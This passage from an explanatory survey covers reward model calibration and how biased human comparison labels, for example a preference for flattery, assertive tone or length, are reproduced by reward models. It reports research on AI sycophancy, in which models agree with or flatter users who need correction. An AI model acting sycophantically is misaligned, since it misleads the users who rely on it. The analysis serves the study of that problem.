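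Confidence fell fastest in models trained on Anthropic's data and the arena votes. Shen and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's labels may have been noisier to begin with. This is plausible, but real differences of taste would also make a model less certain, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two explanations.

The added noise lowered the UltraFeedback model's ECE, but it would not do so for every model. The researchers corrupted only the training labels, not the benchmark's answer key, so a model that had matched the original labels well would have become underconfident when scored against that key. The UltraFeedback model was presumably overconfident at first, so the noise brought its confidence closer to its accuracy. A lower ECE is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned from better labels.

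Another of their experiments shows the gap between the two kinds of reference. Training on more data raised accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset but did not always help on RewardBench, and sometimes hurt. In one comparison, 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF gave a better result than 140,000 from Anthropic's dataset.

### Calibration on benchmarks in 2026

Thies and colleagues tested the Bradley–Terry reward models from the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Each prompt has four responses, one of them correct. The researchers used the Plackett–Luce model to turn each reward model's four scores into probabilities, pooled the predictions for all prompts and positions, and calculated the ECE with ten bins.

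The ten best-calibrated models also tended to be accurate. The scoring method does not guarantee this, since a model that gave every response 25% would have an ECE of zero. The link between calibration and accuracy was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that safety and relevance can vary by degrees, while a small slip can make a mathematical answer entirely wrong. A score that reflects general quality would then be a weaker guide to whether the answer is correct.

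*RewardUQ* compares four ways of estimating how uncertain a reward model is about its scores. Two train several small add-ons to a language model and measure how much the add-ons' scores differ. A third randomly switches off parts of the network and measures how much the score changes, and the fourth calculates the uncertainty statistically from a single linear layer. On RewardBench the four had similar calibration, with an ECE typically below 0.10. The starting model affected overall performance more than the method did.

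These results come from settings selected for good calibration. The researchers tried many settings, discarded those with an ECE above 0.05 on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, and ranked the rest. A developer who skips this step might get a less well calibrated reward model.

The results do not show that calibration consistently improves or worsens with model size. A model with 0.6 billion parameters mostly predicted probabilities near 50% and was slightly overconfident in its more decisive predictions. The paper also attributes the small gains from using larger models to overconfidence, but it uses a different measure there, counting a prediction as confident when the uncertainty ranges around the two scores do not overlap.

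### Learning from ratings and reactions

The ordinal model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* assigns a probability to each rating from 1 to 9. The chance that response A beats response B is the chance that a rating drawn from A's distribution is higher than one drawn from B's. A second version also trains on labels of "good", "normal" and "bad", which push the probability towards ratings of 7–9, 4–6 and 1–3 respectively.

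The ECE over these three quality levels was 0.267 for the original 32-billion-parameter language model, 0.106 after training on preferences, and 0.052 with the quality labels added. These figures are not comparable with an ECE for pairwise choices. Adding the quality labels lowered the model's pairwise accuracy on RewardBench from 91.3% to 88.9%. An AI model produced the general-purpose quality labels, with light manual correction, and the researchers suspect that this introduced its own biases. They also argue that a distribution with two peaks could represent disagreement between annotators, but their calibration test cannot show whether it does because it uses a single verified label per response.

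*WildReward* replaces human annotators with an AI model that reads real chatbot conversations and judges from the user's next message how satisfied they were with each reply. In a sample, 82% of these messages expressed no clear opinion, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. The researchers looked for subtler signs of approval and dropped the unclear cases, which left 186,000 examples with four levels of satisfaction.

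The resulting model had an ECE of 0.028 on RM-Bench, compared with 0.088 for the established reward model ArmoRM, both after rescaling. Predictions with larger score differences were also more accurate, and accuracy rose to 87% when the team kept only the half with the largest differences. The team also tested the model against users' reactions in 948 held-out conversations, but measured only how well it ranked responses, not whether its probabilities were right.

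The calibration test used RM-Bench's "normal" level. The benchmark also has a "hard" level, designed to test whether style and length mislead a model. From normal to hard, accuracy fell from 78% to 70% for the larger *WildReward* model and from 72% to 42% for Skywork-Reward-Gemma, a leading reward model with 27 billion parameters. A reward model's predicted chance that the response it scores higher is the better one is always at least 50%, so a model that is right only 42% of the time must have an ECE of at least 0.08 on those pairs. Rescaling the scores cannot bring the ECE below that unless it reverses their order.

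Users' reactions have biases too. People often complained when a chatbot correctly refused a sensitive request. *WildReward* used an AI model to find these complaints and corrected the 572 affected labels, about 0.3% of the dataset. Without this correction, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 90% to 29% on prompts that call for a refusal, and rose from 72% to 97% on harmless prompts that call for an answer. Shen and colleagues had randomly flipped about a hundred times as large a share of their labels, and 13 of their 16 models kept at least 90% of their peak accuracy. The comparison is loose, because the fall to 29% is for a single type of prompt and Shen and colleagues' result is for whole test sets. But the 572 complaints all counted against refusals, whereas the random flips favoured no particular kind of response.

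## Why does a perfect fit to biased labels reproduce the bias?

A reward model learns one-sided errors like these as readily as real preferences, because the training loss depends on how often annotators choose each response, not on why. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* what follows for an idealised reward model that has unlimited data and can give any score to any response.

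### The loss is lowest at the label probabilities

When annotators chose A in 70 of 100 similar pairs, the loss was lowest at a prediction of 70%. The same holds for any probability p that annotators choose A. If the model predicts q, the average loss is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) = h(p) + KL(p, q)

The first part, h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), is the entropy of the labels. It is large when annotators are divided, and it does not depend on the prediction. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the prediction q is from the label probability p. It is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. If some set of scores makes q = p for every pair, those scores have the lowest possible loss, and any other scores with the same loss make the same predictions.

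Since a score difference is the log-odds of the prediction, at the lowest loss it equals the log-odds of the labels:

r(A) − r(B) = log[p / (1 − p)]

Now let t be the log-odds with which careful judges prefer A, and let b be the amount by which the annotators' bias shifts them. The label log-odds are t + b, so

r(A) − r(B) = t + b

The fitted scores contain the whole bias. If the bias favors a feature of the responses, such as flattery, each flattering response scores higher than careful judges' preferences would justify.

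We can always write the bias as an added term, since b can be defined as whatever separates the labels from the target. Assuming that b is constant for all pairs of a certain kind is a stronger assumption, but it has some theoretical support. In *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, Jiang and Nachum (2019) consider people who label individual cases and are biased against some group. They assume that the labels stay as close to the true ones as a given overall amount of bias allows. The biased probabilities then equal the true ones multiplied by an exponential factor and rescaled to add up to 1, which adds a term to the log-odds. By the same reasoning, annotators who choose flattering responses too often, but otherwise stay as close as possible to careful judgement, would shift the log-odds of every such pair by the same amount.

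### A flattering wrong answer

Suppose a user states a mistaken belief. One response corrects it, and the other agrees with it and compliments the user. Careful judges prefer the correct response 70% of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.85. The annotators share a bias towards flattery that lowers the log-odds by 1.2, to −0.35, so they choose the correct response only 41% of the time.

A model that fits these labels perfectly scores the correct response 0.35 below the flattering one, so it predicts that labelers will choose the correct response 41% of the time. Its point on a reliability diagram lies exactly on the diagonal, even though it ranks the wrong answer higher in every pair of this kind.

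Splitting the test data into groups does not reveal this bias, although it exposed the length-related errors earlier. The prediction equals the label probability in every pair, so the averages agree in any group. A developer who suspected flattery and tested only the flattering pairs would find that the prediction and the frequency were both 41%. The stricter pairwise calibration of Halpern and colleagues compares predictions with the same annotators' votes, so it would not show an error either.

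Training also pushes the model away from the careful judges' answer. On these labels, a model that predicted 70% would have an average loss of 0.85 per pair, compared with 0.68 for the model that predicts 41%.

Random errors have a milder effect. If careful judges supplied the labels and a software fault flipped 20% of them, the correct response would win 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of the time. The fitted lead would shrink from 0.85 to 0.49, but the correct response would still score higher. The table compares the two kinds of error for pairs on which careful judges agree to different degrees.

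| Careful judges choose the correct response | Labels with a bias of 1.2 towards flattery | Labels with 20% flipped at random |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 74% |
| 80% | 55% | 68% |
| 70% | 41% | 62% |
| 60% | 31% | 56% |
| 50% | 23% | 50% |

The random flips reverse none of these preferences, but the bias reverses every preference weaker than 1.2 in log-odds, equivalent to a preference of about 77%. The bias therefore does the most harm where careful judges have only a moderate preference. Where they nearly all agree, bias and noise look almost the same. For example, either one could lower the correct response's win rate from 90% to 73%, and you couldn't tell from the win rate alone which one did.

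The damage is also easy to miss in an overall average. Suppose flattering wrong answers appear in 10% of the pairs, and the labels in the rest are unbiased. On the affected pairs, the best predictor of the labels agrees with careful judges 30% of the time instead of 70%, which lowers overall agreement by only 4 points. This biased model agrees with annotators on 59% of the affected pairs, while a model that scored the correct answers higher would agree on 41%. The second model's overall accuracy on the labels would be nearly 2 points lower, so a developer who chose by held-out accuracy would pick the model that scores flattery higher.

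Similar problems arise in ordinary linear regression. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, study models trained on a stand-in for the outcome of interest. If the stand-in's errors are unrelated to the predictors and to the true outcome, the estimated coefficients are still correct on average. If the errors are correlated with a predictor, they bias that predictor's coefficient and make the predictions systematically wrong. They also discuss earlier work on predicting crime from arrest records, which found that adding a predictor, such as the level of policing in a neighbourhood, can make predictions of the true outcome worse.

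A more capable reward model may agree less often with careful judges, even as it predicts biased labels better. When labels favor flattery, a model that learns to detect flattery will predict them better by rewarding it, which a cruder model cannot do.

### From single pairs to average rewards

The example compares one response with one other, but a language model can answer the same prompt in many ways. Shapira and colleagues take a prompt that contains a false belief and sort the possible responses into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user. A mixed pair has one response of each kind. They define a bias statistic for the prompt:

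B = average, over mixed pairs, of the log-odds that annotators choose the agreeing response

The goal is to predict the reward gap, which is the average reward of the agreeing responses minus the average reward of the correcting ones. Each average weights responses by how likely the base policy is to produce them. The sign of the gap determines whether mild optimisation makes the language model more or less sycophantic.

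Their Theorem 4 applies when annotators' preferences follow the same formula as the reward model, such as Bradley–Terry. The reward gap is then positive exactly when B is positive, and the proof shows that the two are equal. In each mixed pair, the score difference equals the label log-odds. The average score difference over all mixed pairs is the reward gap, and the average log-odds is B. If every mixed pair resembled the flattery example, both would be 0.35.

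The bias statistic B combines label bias with the careful judges' own preference. In the example, B is 0.35, the sum of −0.85 from the careful judges' preference for correction and 1.2 from the annotators' bias. If the annotators' bias were only 0.5, B would be −0.35, and the reward model would favour correct responses, but by much less than the careful judges do. A negative B therefore does not show that the labels are unbiased.

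Log-odds give heavy losses more weight than a simple count of wins does. Suppose 90% of the agreeing responses are tactful, and annotators choose them over a correction 60% of the time. The other 10% endorse something so absurd that annotators choose them only 1% of the time. Agreeing responses then win 54% of the mixed comparisons. The log-odds are 0.41 for the tactful responses and −4.60 for the absurd ones, so the average is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09. The reward model therefore gives agreeing responses a lower average score than corrections, even though they win most of the comparisons. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen at any win rate below 100%, if the rare losses are lopsided enough.

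Collecting prompts from both sides of a debate does not remove this kind of bias, because the bias favours whatever the user believes. Annotators may prefer agreement both with a user who calls a policy a disaster and with one who calls it a triumph. B is then positive for both prompts, and the model can learn to reward agreement in general.

Shapira and colleagues measured how often rewards favour agreement in practice. They used factual questions in which the user also offered a wrong guess or challenged a correct answer. For each prompt, they had language models write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that gave the correct answer, then scored them with three public reward models trained on human comparisons. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

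This result shows that the reward gap exists, but it does not test Theorem 4, because the researchers did not collect the annotators' choices needed to calculate B. They also produced the two sets of responses with different instructions, one asking for support and the other for accuracy, so some of the gap may reflect a preference for a warmer or more confident style.

### When the Bradley–Terry model does not hold

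Theorem 4 requires a set of scores that reproduces every label probability, but such scores may not exist for real preferences. In the Bradley–Terry model, log-odds add up along a chain. If the log-odds of choosing A over B are 1 and those of choosing B over C are 1, then those of choosing A over C must be 2. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which preferences form a cycle. Responses a and b agree with the user, while c and d correct them. Annotators choose b over d 98% of the time, d over c 94% of the time, and c over b 64% of the time. No set of scores can put b above d, d above c, and c above b.

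In this case B is 0.316, so the annotators' average log-odds favour agreement, but this is entirely because b almost always beats d. In the other three mixed pairs, annotators lean towards the correction. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores give b only a 58% chance of beating d, and they put the agreeing responses 0.066 below the correcting ones on average, so the reward favours correction.

Theorem 5 limits how far the two can diverge:

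reward gap ≥ B − ε / [δ(1 − δ)]

Here ε is the average absolute difference between the label probability and the model's prediction over the mixed pairs, and all of these probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. The bound divides ε by δ(1 − δ) because log-odds change quickly near 0% and 100%, where a small error in probability can mean a large error in score. Suppose B is 0.35 and all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%. If the predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average, the subtracted term is 0.02/0.09, or 0.22, so the reward gap is at least 0.13. If they are off by 5 points, the subtracted term is 0.56, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the reward favours agreement. In the circular example, the predictions are off by about 17 points.

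ε can be large even when the expected calibration error is low, because ε counts the error in every pair, as Halpern and colleagues' pairwise calibration does.

Votes from Chatbot Arena, the public contest between chatbots, provide some evidence on how the Bradley–Terry model fails in practice. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million votes on 129 chatbots, each of which has a single score. They tested whether users judge closely related chatbots more decisively than the scores predict, by fitting a multiplier k to each kind of pair:

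log-odds that i beats j = k × (score of i − score of j)

The multiplier is 1 for unrelated chatbots by definition. It was 1.37 for two versions of the same model, 1.26 for two sizes from the same generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same developer. A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 70% to 76%. For example, the larger version of Meta's Llama 3 beat the smaller one in 64.7% of their decisive votes, compared with the 60.3% predicted from their results against other chatbots. One explanation is that two similar answers differ in only a few details, so the better one wins more consistently, while a choice between very different answers depends more on taste.

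Multipliers like these change the size of a preference but not its direction. If k were 1.37 in the flattery example, annotators would choose the correct response 38% of the time when the scores implied 41%. The model would be slightly miscalibrated, but it would still score the flattering answer higher for the same reason as before. Circular preferences could do more damage, but they seem to matter little in the Arena data, where models designed to capture them predicted new votes hardly any better than ordinary scores did.

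Bakshi and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to reward models. An Arena score summarises a chatbot's answers to many prompts, whereas a reward model scores one response to one prompt. In human comparisons of summaries, they found a multiplier of 1.17 for pairs written by the same model, but the effect did not appear when they used only the dataset's training portion.

### Why comparisons alone cannot separate bias from preference

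In the flattery example, the label log-odds are −0.35, and any target preference fits as long as the bias makes up the difference. Careful judges might choose the correct response 70% of the time, while the annotators are biased by 1.2 towards flattery. The judges might instead choose it 41% of the time, while the annotators are unbiased, or 21% of the time, while the annotators are biased by 1.0 against flattery. All three explanations predict the same labels, however many annotators are asked.

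*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) makes a similar argument about behaviour in general. It describes a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, combined with a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all of the person's biases. An observer sees only the actions, and for any reward function there is some planner that leads to them, such as one that produces the same actions whatever the person wants. Even perfect knowledge of how someone behaves in every situation therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

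Scientists often prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies both the planner and the reward function. They show that some absurd explanations of a person's behaviour are nearly as short as any explanation can be. In one, the person wants nothing and acts by rote. In another, the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do at each moment. A program can build either from a description of the behaviour with little extra code. Reversing both the reward function and how the planner responds to it also turns any explanation into another that fits equally well and is about as short.

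Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a proof, that a sensible account of human wants and biases is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify many details about how each bias works. But if people's choices do come from values distorted by biases, describing those values and biases might be the shortest way to describe the choices. Their result about the absurd explanations does not depend on the claim that the sensible account is longer. The absurd explanations are at most slightly longer than the sensible one, so simplicity gives little reason to reject them.

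For comparison labels, the perfectly rational person corresponds to annotators with no bias, who always choose what a careful judge would want. Developers assume this, often without saying so, when they treat a reward model's score as a measure of quality. The person who wants nothing corresponds to annotators whose labels reflect only bias.

The reversed explanation is easier to dismiss. It would mean that annotators on every topic consistently choose whatever a careful judge would reject. A developer can rule this out by assuming that the bias depends only on a few features, such as length and flattery. This assumption is reasonable, but it comes from general knowledge about people, not from the labels.

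Even this assumption does not determine the size of the bias. Suppose flattery adds 1.2 to a response's fitted score. One developer could count all of it as bias, and another could count it as a real preference for a kind tone. Both explanations use the same single number under different names, so neither would be simpler even if everyone agreed on how to measure simplicity.

People often agree about what others want and when they have made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which they call normative assumptions. Statistical corrections also rely on outside assumptions. Jiang and Nachum assume that the true labels satisfy a chosen standard of fairness, such as a protected group receiving positive labels at the same rate as everyone else. Mikhaeil and colleagues predict diabetes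 from survey answers about diagnoses, which miss more cases among people without health insurance. They correct for this using public health research on how common the disease really is. When such knowledge is limited, they recommend varying the uncertain assumptions to see how much the predictions change.

Careful judges could provide the outside information for a reward model by evaluating a sample of the pairs. But they would need a clear standard because, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue, opinions on questions of value can be unsettled.

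### A medical score calibrated to cost

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that health systems use to find patients with complex needs, who may then receive help from dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The algorithm uses one year of insurance claims to predict a patient's medical costs in the next year, and its inputs do not include race. Health systems use this prediction as a guide to how much care the patient needs, which the researchers measured separately.

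The researchers obtained scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. They compared the scores with the patients' later costs and with their health records, including diagnoses and blood tests.

The scores were well calibrated to cost for both groups. At the median score, later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. Among the top 5% of scores, they averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. Comparing predicted with actual costs, even separately by race, would have revealed little wrong.

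The health records showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, above which the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

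The disparity arose because less money was spent on Black patients who were equally ill, an average of $1,801 less per year for the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers point to barriers such as transport and childcare, and to discrimination and mistrust in the health system. A better prediction of cost would not have removed the gap because, as Obermeyer and colleagues put it, "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health". Cost corresponds to the comparison label in the flattery example, and illness corresponds to the careful judges' preference.

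Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) point out in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* that a model can be calibrated for every group and still preserve a bias in the outcome it predicts. Their example is a model that predicts parole violations when police are more likely to accuse members of minorities unfairly.

To measure the effect of the label, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, each on a different outcome, and tested them on held-out patients. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs from emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The models' predictive performance differed much less. For example, the group selected by the cost model accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for the group selected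 by the model of chronic conditions.

Doctors who reviewed the scores raised the share of Black patients in the programme only slightly. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose patients at random among those with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%.

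The manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients nationwide and confirmed the disparity. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the same inputs and training process but changed the label from future cost to an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Some improvement was to be expected, because the new label included health and the test measured health. But the manufacturer could not have learned that the change was needed from the original label or from a calibration test against it.

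## Which systematic biases do human comparison labels contain?

Obermeyer and colleagues could show that medical costs were a biased label because they also had patients' health records. Comparison labels rarely come with a second record like this, so researchers need other ways to decide whether a pattern in them is a bias. One test is whether annotators prefer an answer that is verifiably false, such as a wrong date for a treaty. The other is whether their preference reverses when they have more time, know more, or take more care. The pattern must also follow some feature of the responses, because scattered mistakes are noise.

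A preference for long or warm answers may fail both tests. If someone reads two answers closely and still prefers the warmer one, the label correctly records that preference, even if a developer has reasons not to train on it. The second test works less well on questions of value, where extra information may create a new opinion instead of revealing a settled one.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering users when they need correction. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, made an early attempt to find its source in human labels. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's crowdworker comparisons, a public dataset known as HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive. The researchers then fitted the formula

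P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1, 0 or −1, depending on which response has more of the feature, and each α is that feature's weight, inferred from the workers' choices. This is a Bradley–Terry model in which a response's score is a weighted sum of named features.

The formula predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to win. No single feature changed a response's probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Moving from 50% to 56% is a shift of 0.24 in log-odds, a fifth of the 1.2 assumed in the earlier flattery example. A shift that size would reverse a preference only if the other response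 would otherwise have won less than 56% of the time.

The regression does not establish a bias by either test, because users are often right and the feature counts agreement with correct beliefs as well as mistaken ones. Including truthfulness as a separate feature helps only to the extent that GPT-4 could tell true statements from false ones.

A second experiment by Sharma and colleagues comes closer to the test of verifiable falsehood. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. Five crowdworkers per prompt chose between a response that explained the mistake and one that convincingly agreed with it. The workers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions, those that the chatbot Claude 2 rated more likely to be true.

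The researchers deliberately made the experiment difficult. They used a reward model to help pick each agreeing response from 4,096 drafts, and the workers could not look anything up. Most false answers in ordinary datasets are probably less persuasive. But the workers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, which should have made the misconceptions easier to reject.

People may judge differently when the answer is about their own conduct. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with about 800 people each. In the first, participants read about a dispute from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They imagined themselves as the poster and read an AI response that took either the poster's side or the forum's. In the second, participants discussed a real conflict of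 their own with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot.

In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic AI about 9% higher for quality on average. Those who received its advice also considered themselves, or the poster they imagined being, more in the right, by 62% in the first experiment and 25% in the second. This suggests that the advice changed the standard they judged it by. However, each participant saw only one version, so these are ratings, not comparison labels. Someone who saw both responses side by side might notice what the flattering one left out. The forum's verdict is also a majority opinion about manners and morals, so disagreeing with it is weaker evidence of a mistake than getting a date wrong.

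### Warranted and unwarranted agreement

A chatbot should agree with a user who states a true fact or describes a sensible decision. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) therefore tried to separate warranted from unwarranted agreement. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets of human choices and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. That left 41,783 graded instances.

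A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, sorted each claim into one of seven categories, including valid, invalid and contested. It also rated each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The main measure, the margin, is the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable. The last column of the table excludes ties.

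| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equal | Preferred response less agreeable | Margin | Win rate of the more agreeable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% | 52% |

Community Alignment asked people in five countries to choose among four responses, then paired the chosen response with each of the other three. The more agreeable response had a small margin, partly because many pairs were ties, but even without the ties it won only slightly more often than it lost.

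The margins vary with the kind of claim the user made:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1% | +11.5% | +3.1% |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

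Much of the preference for agreement is therefore sound, because it appears where the user is right. The most troubling case is invalid moral claims, where Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable response by a wide margin, while Community Alignment's annotators leaned slightly the other way. That slight lean may be chance, because the researchers reported any group with more than 100 pairs, and in a group of about that size chance would typically move the margin by about 7 percentage points.

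The team also flagged each response that agreed with a user's claim when it should have corrected or qualified it. In 80–87% of pairs, either both responses were flagged or neither was. Pairs where only the preferred response was flagged were slightly more common than pairs where only the rejected one was, by 2.3 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment.

These gaps look negligible partly because they are averages over all pairs, including the many in which the responses did not differ. When exactly one response agreed inappropriately, annotators chose it 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. A careful judge would presumably choose it less than half the time, unless it was better in other ways. A reward model learns from how often annotators choose the response with a feature over one without it, so these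 win rates are a better measure than the gaps of how strongly the labels train the model to favor that feature.

Annotators more reliably rejected the opposite mistake, wrongly challenging a valid claim. When exactly one response did this, Chatbot Arena voters rejected that response 74% of the time.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation of sycophancy, that annotators generally prefer agreement and so teach models to flatter. They propose that the pressure comes more narrowly from particular mixtures of claims, users and instructions. They add that if a dataset is full of valid claims, annotators could reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to associate agreement with reward in general. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) also weakens the simple explanation. It found that most sycophancy in three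 open models was present before preference training, which raised it in only 4 of 9 comparisons.

The Meta results depend on an AI grader. It matched the majority of three human graders on 92% of 299 test responses, but other AI graders often disagreed with it. On a shared set of pairs, it flagged 42% of responses for inappropriate agreement, while two other models flagged 31% and 32%. All three AI graders found positive overall margins in all three datasets. Grading errors unrelated to which response won would shrink the measured margins, so the true preference for agreement could be somewhat stronger.

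*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also found small differences, using broader measures of how responses protect a user's self-image. The study compared preferred and rejected responses to 1,445 requests for advice from three preference datasets, one of which has AI-generated labels. Preferred responses offered emotional validation 38% of the time, compared with 33% for rejected ones. They were also more often indirect (58% compared with 54%), meaning that they hedged or made vague suggestions instead of giving clear guidance.

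In 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, validation was rare, appearing in 5% of preferred responses and 4% of rejected ones, while 47% of preferred responses were indirect, compared with 41% of rejected ones. Preferred responses were no more likely to accept the user's framing in either sample. *ELEPHANT* counts validation whether or not the user deserved it, so these differences could reflect a real preference for tact. Kindness is a weaker justification for indirectness when a user has asked what to do, but this result also needs to be compared with careful judgement before it counts as a bias.

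### Assertive tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied assertive writing in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They asked one group of crowdworkers to rate the overall quality of AI-written news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides on a scale of 1 to 5, and another group to mark specific errors in the same texts. Refusals to answer lowered the quality rating the most. Factual errors and details that contradicted the user's request lowered it much less.

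As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers a response that a model had written for a different prompt. Workers correctly marked these responses as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in them, although they had been instructed to judge facts regardless of the prompt. The researchers suspect that workers form an overall impression first and let it influence how they judge each error.

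In the main experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write either assertively, as if very knowledgeable, or cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic. They carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error and compared their results with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers missed factual errors overall, and missed more of them in assertive texts. They also thought the cautious texts contained more factual errors than texts written without instructions about tone, whereas the researchers found fewer.

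When the researchers checked the texts more closely, they reached the opposite verdict from the crowdworkers on which were more accurate. This is close to a preference that reverses when people judge more carefully, though the researchers caution that their own checks were not strictly unbiased. The crowdworkers also saw two texts at a time but rated them and marked errors instead of giving comparison labels.

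Assertiveness correlated strongly with quality ratings (0.68, where 1 is a perfect correlation). This does not show that tone caused the higher ratings, because good answers may also sound more confident. The comparison of factual errors is better evidence because it compares the crowdworkers' judgement with a closer check of the same texts.

Complex language had a correlation of 0.53 with quality, but texts with more complex language were also less likely to contain factual errors in the study. A preference for complex writing might therefore lead annotators towards more accurate answers, at least in texts like these. Treating every stylistic preference as a bias would discard some useful information.

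### Length and formatting

Length is harder to classify as a bias because a longer answer may contain more useful information or more padding. Suppose annotators choose the longer response in 60% of comparisons. Their labels are biased towards length only if careful readers would choose it less often. If careful readers would choose it more often, the annotators undervalue length, perhaps because they skim.

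*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as spurious if true quality does not depend on it once the prompt and the response's other features are fixed. As with flattery, preference data alone cannot fully determine which features meet this definition.

Length is especially hard to classify because it can be linked to quality in several ways at once. Lamparth and colleagues' definition counts length as relevant if it still tracks quality after the other features are fixed, even if annotators also reward padding. They do not try to separate the useful and misleading parts of a feature, which they say would take stronger evidence, such as labels of known quality or experiments that change the feature.

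Hosking and colleagues' results provide some indirect evidence about length. Their cautious texts tended to be shorter, and the researchers suggest that these texts contained fewer factual errors because they made fewer factual claims. The crowdworkers did not give the texts credit for the lower number of errors. However, tone and length changed together, so the experiment cannot separate a bias against short answers from a bias against cautious ones.

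The crowdworkers also underestimated the repetition in assertive or complex texts. Raters might therefore be more likely to miss padding in confident prose. Researchers could test this by adding repetition to an answer without changing its content or tone, then checking whether it wins more often.

Formatting can also be a legitimate reason to prefer a response, as when a numbered list makes instructions easier to follow. The preference becomes a bias if the list leads annotators to accept a wrong step they would have caught in plain text. Zhang and colleagues found that format and level of detail are also common sources of disagreement between annotators, which suggests that part of the preference is ordinary taste.

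### Who chooses, and in what role

The three datasets in the Meta study come from different kinds of annotators. In HH-RLHF, paid crowdworkers act as the user and pick the more helpful response. Chatbot Arena's voters are members of the public who judge answers to their own prompts. Community Alignment recruited people in several countries to study differences in values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that these arrangements put people in different roles. For example, an Arena voter may choose the answer they personally find more pleasing, while a Community Alignment annotator may think more about values.

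This explanation is plausible, but the study does not test it, because the datasets also differ in content. About 92% of the HH-RLHF examples involve factual claims, compared with 59% in Community Alignment, where users talk about themselves much more often. The responses differ too, since those in the Arena usually come from two different models.

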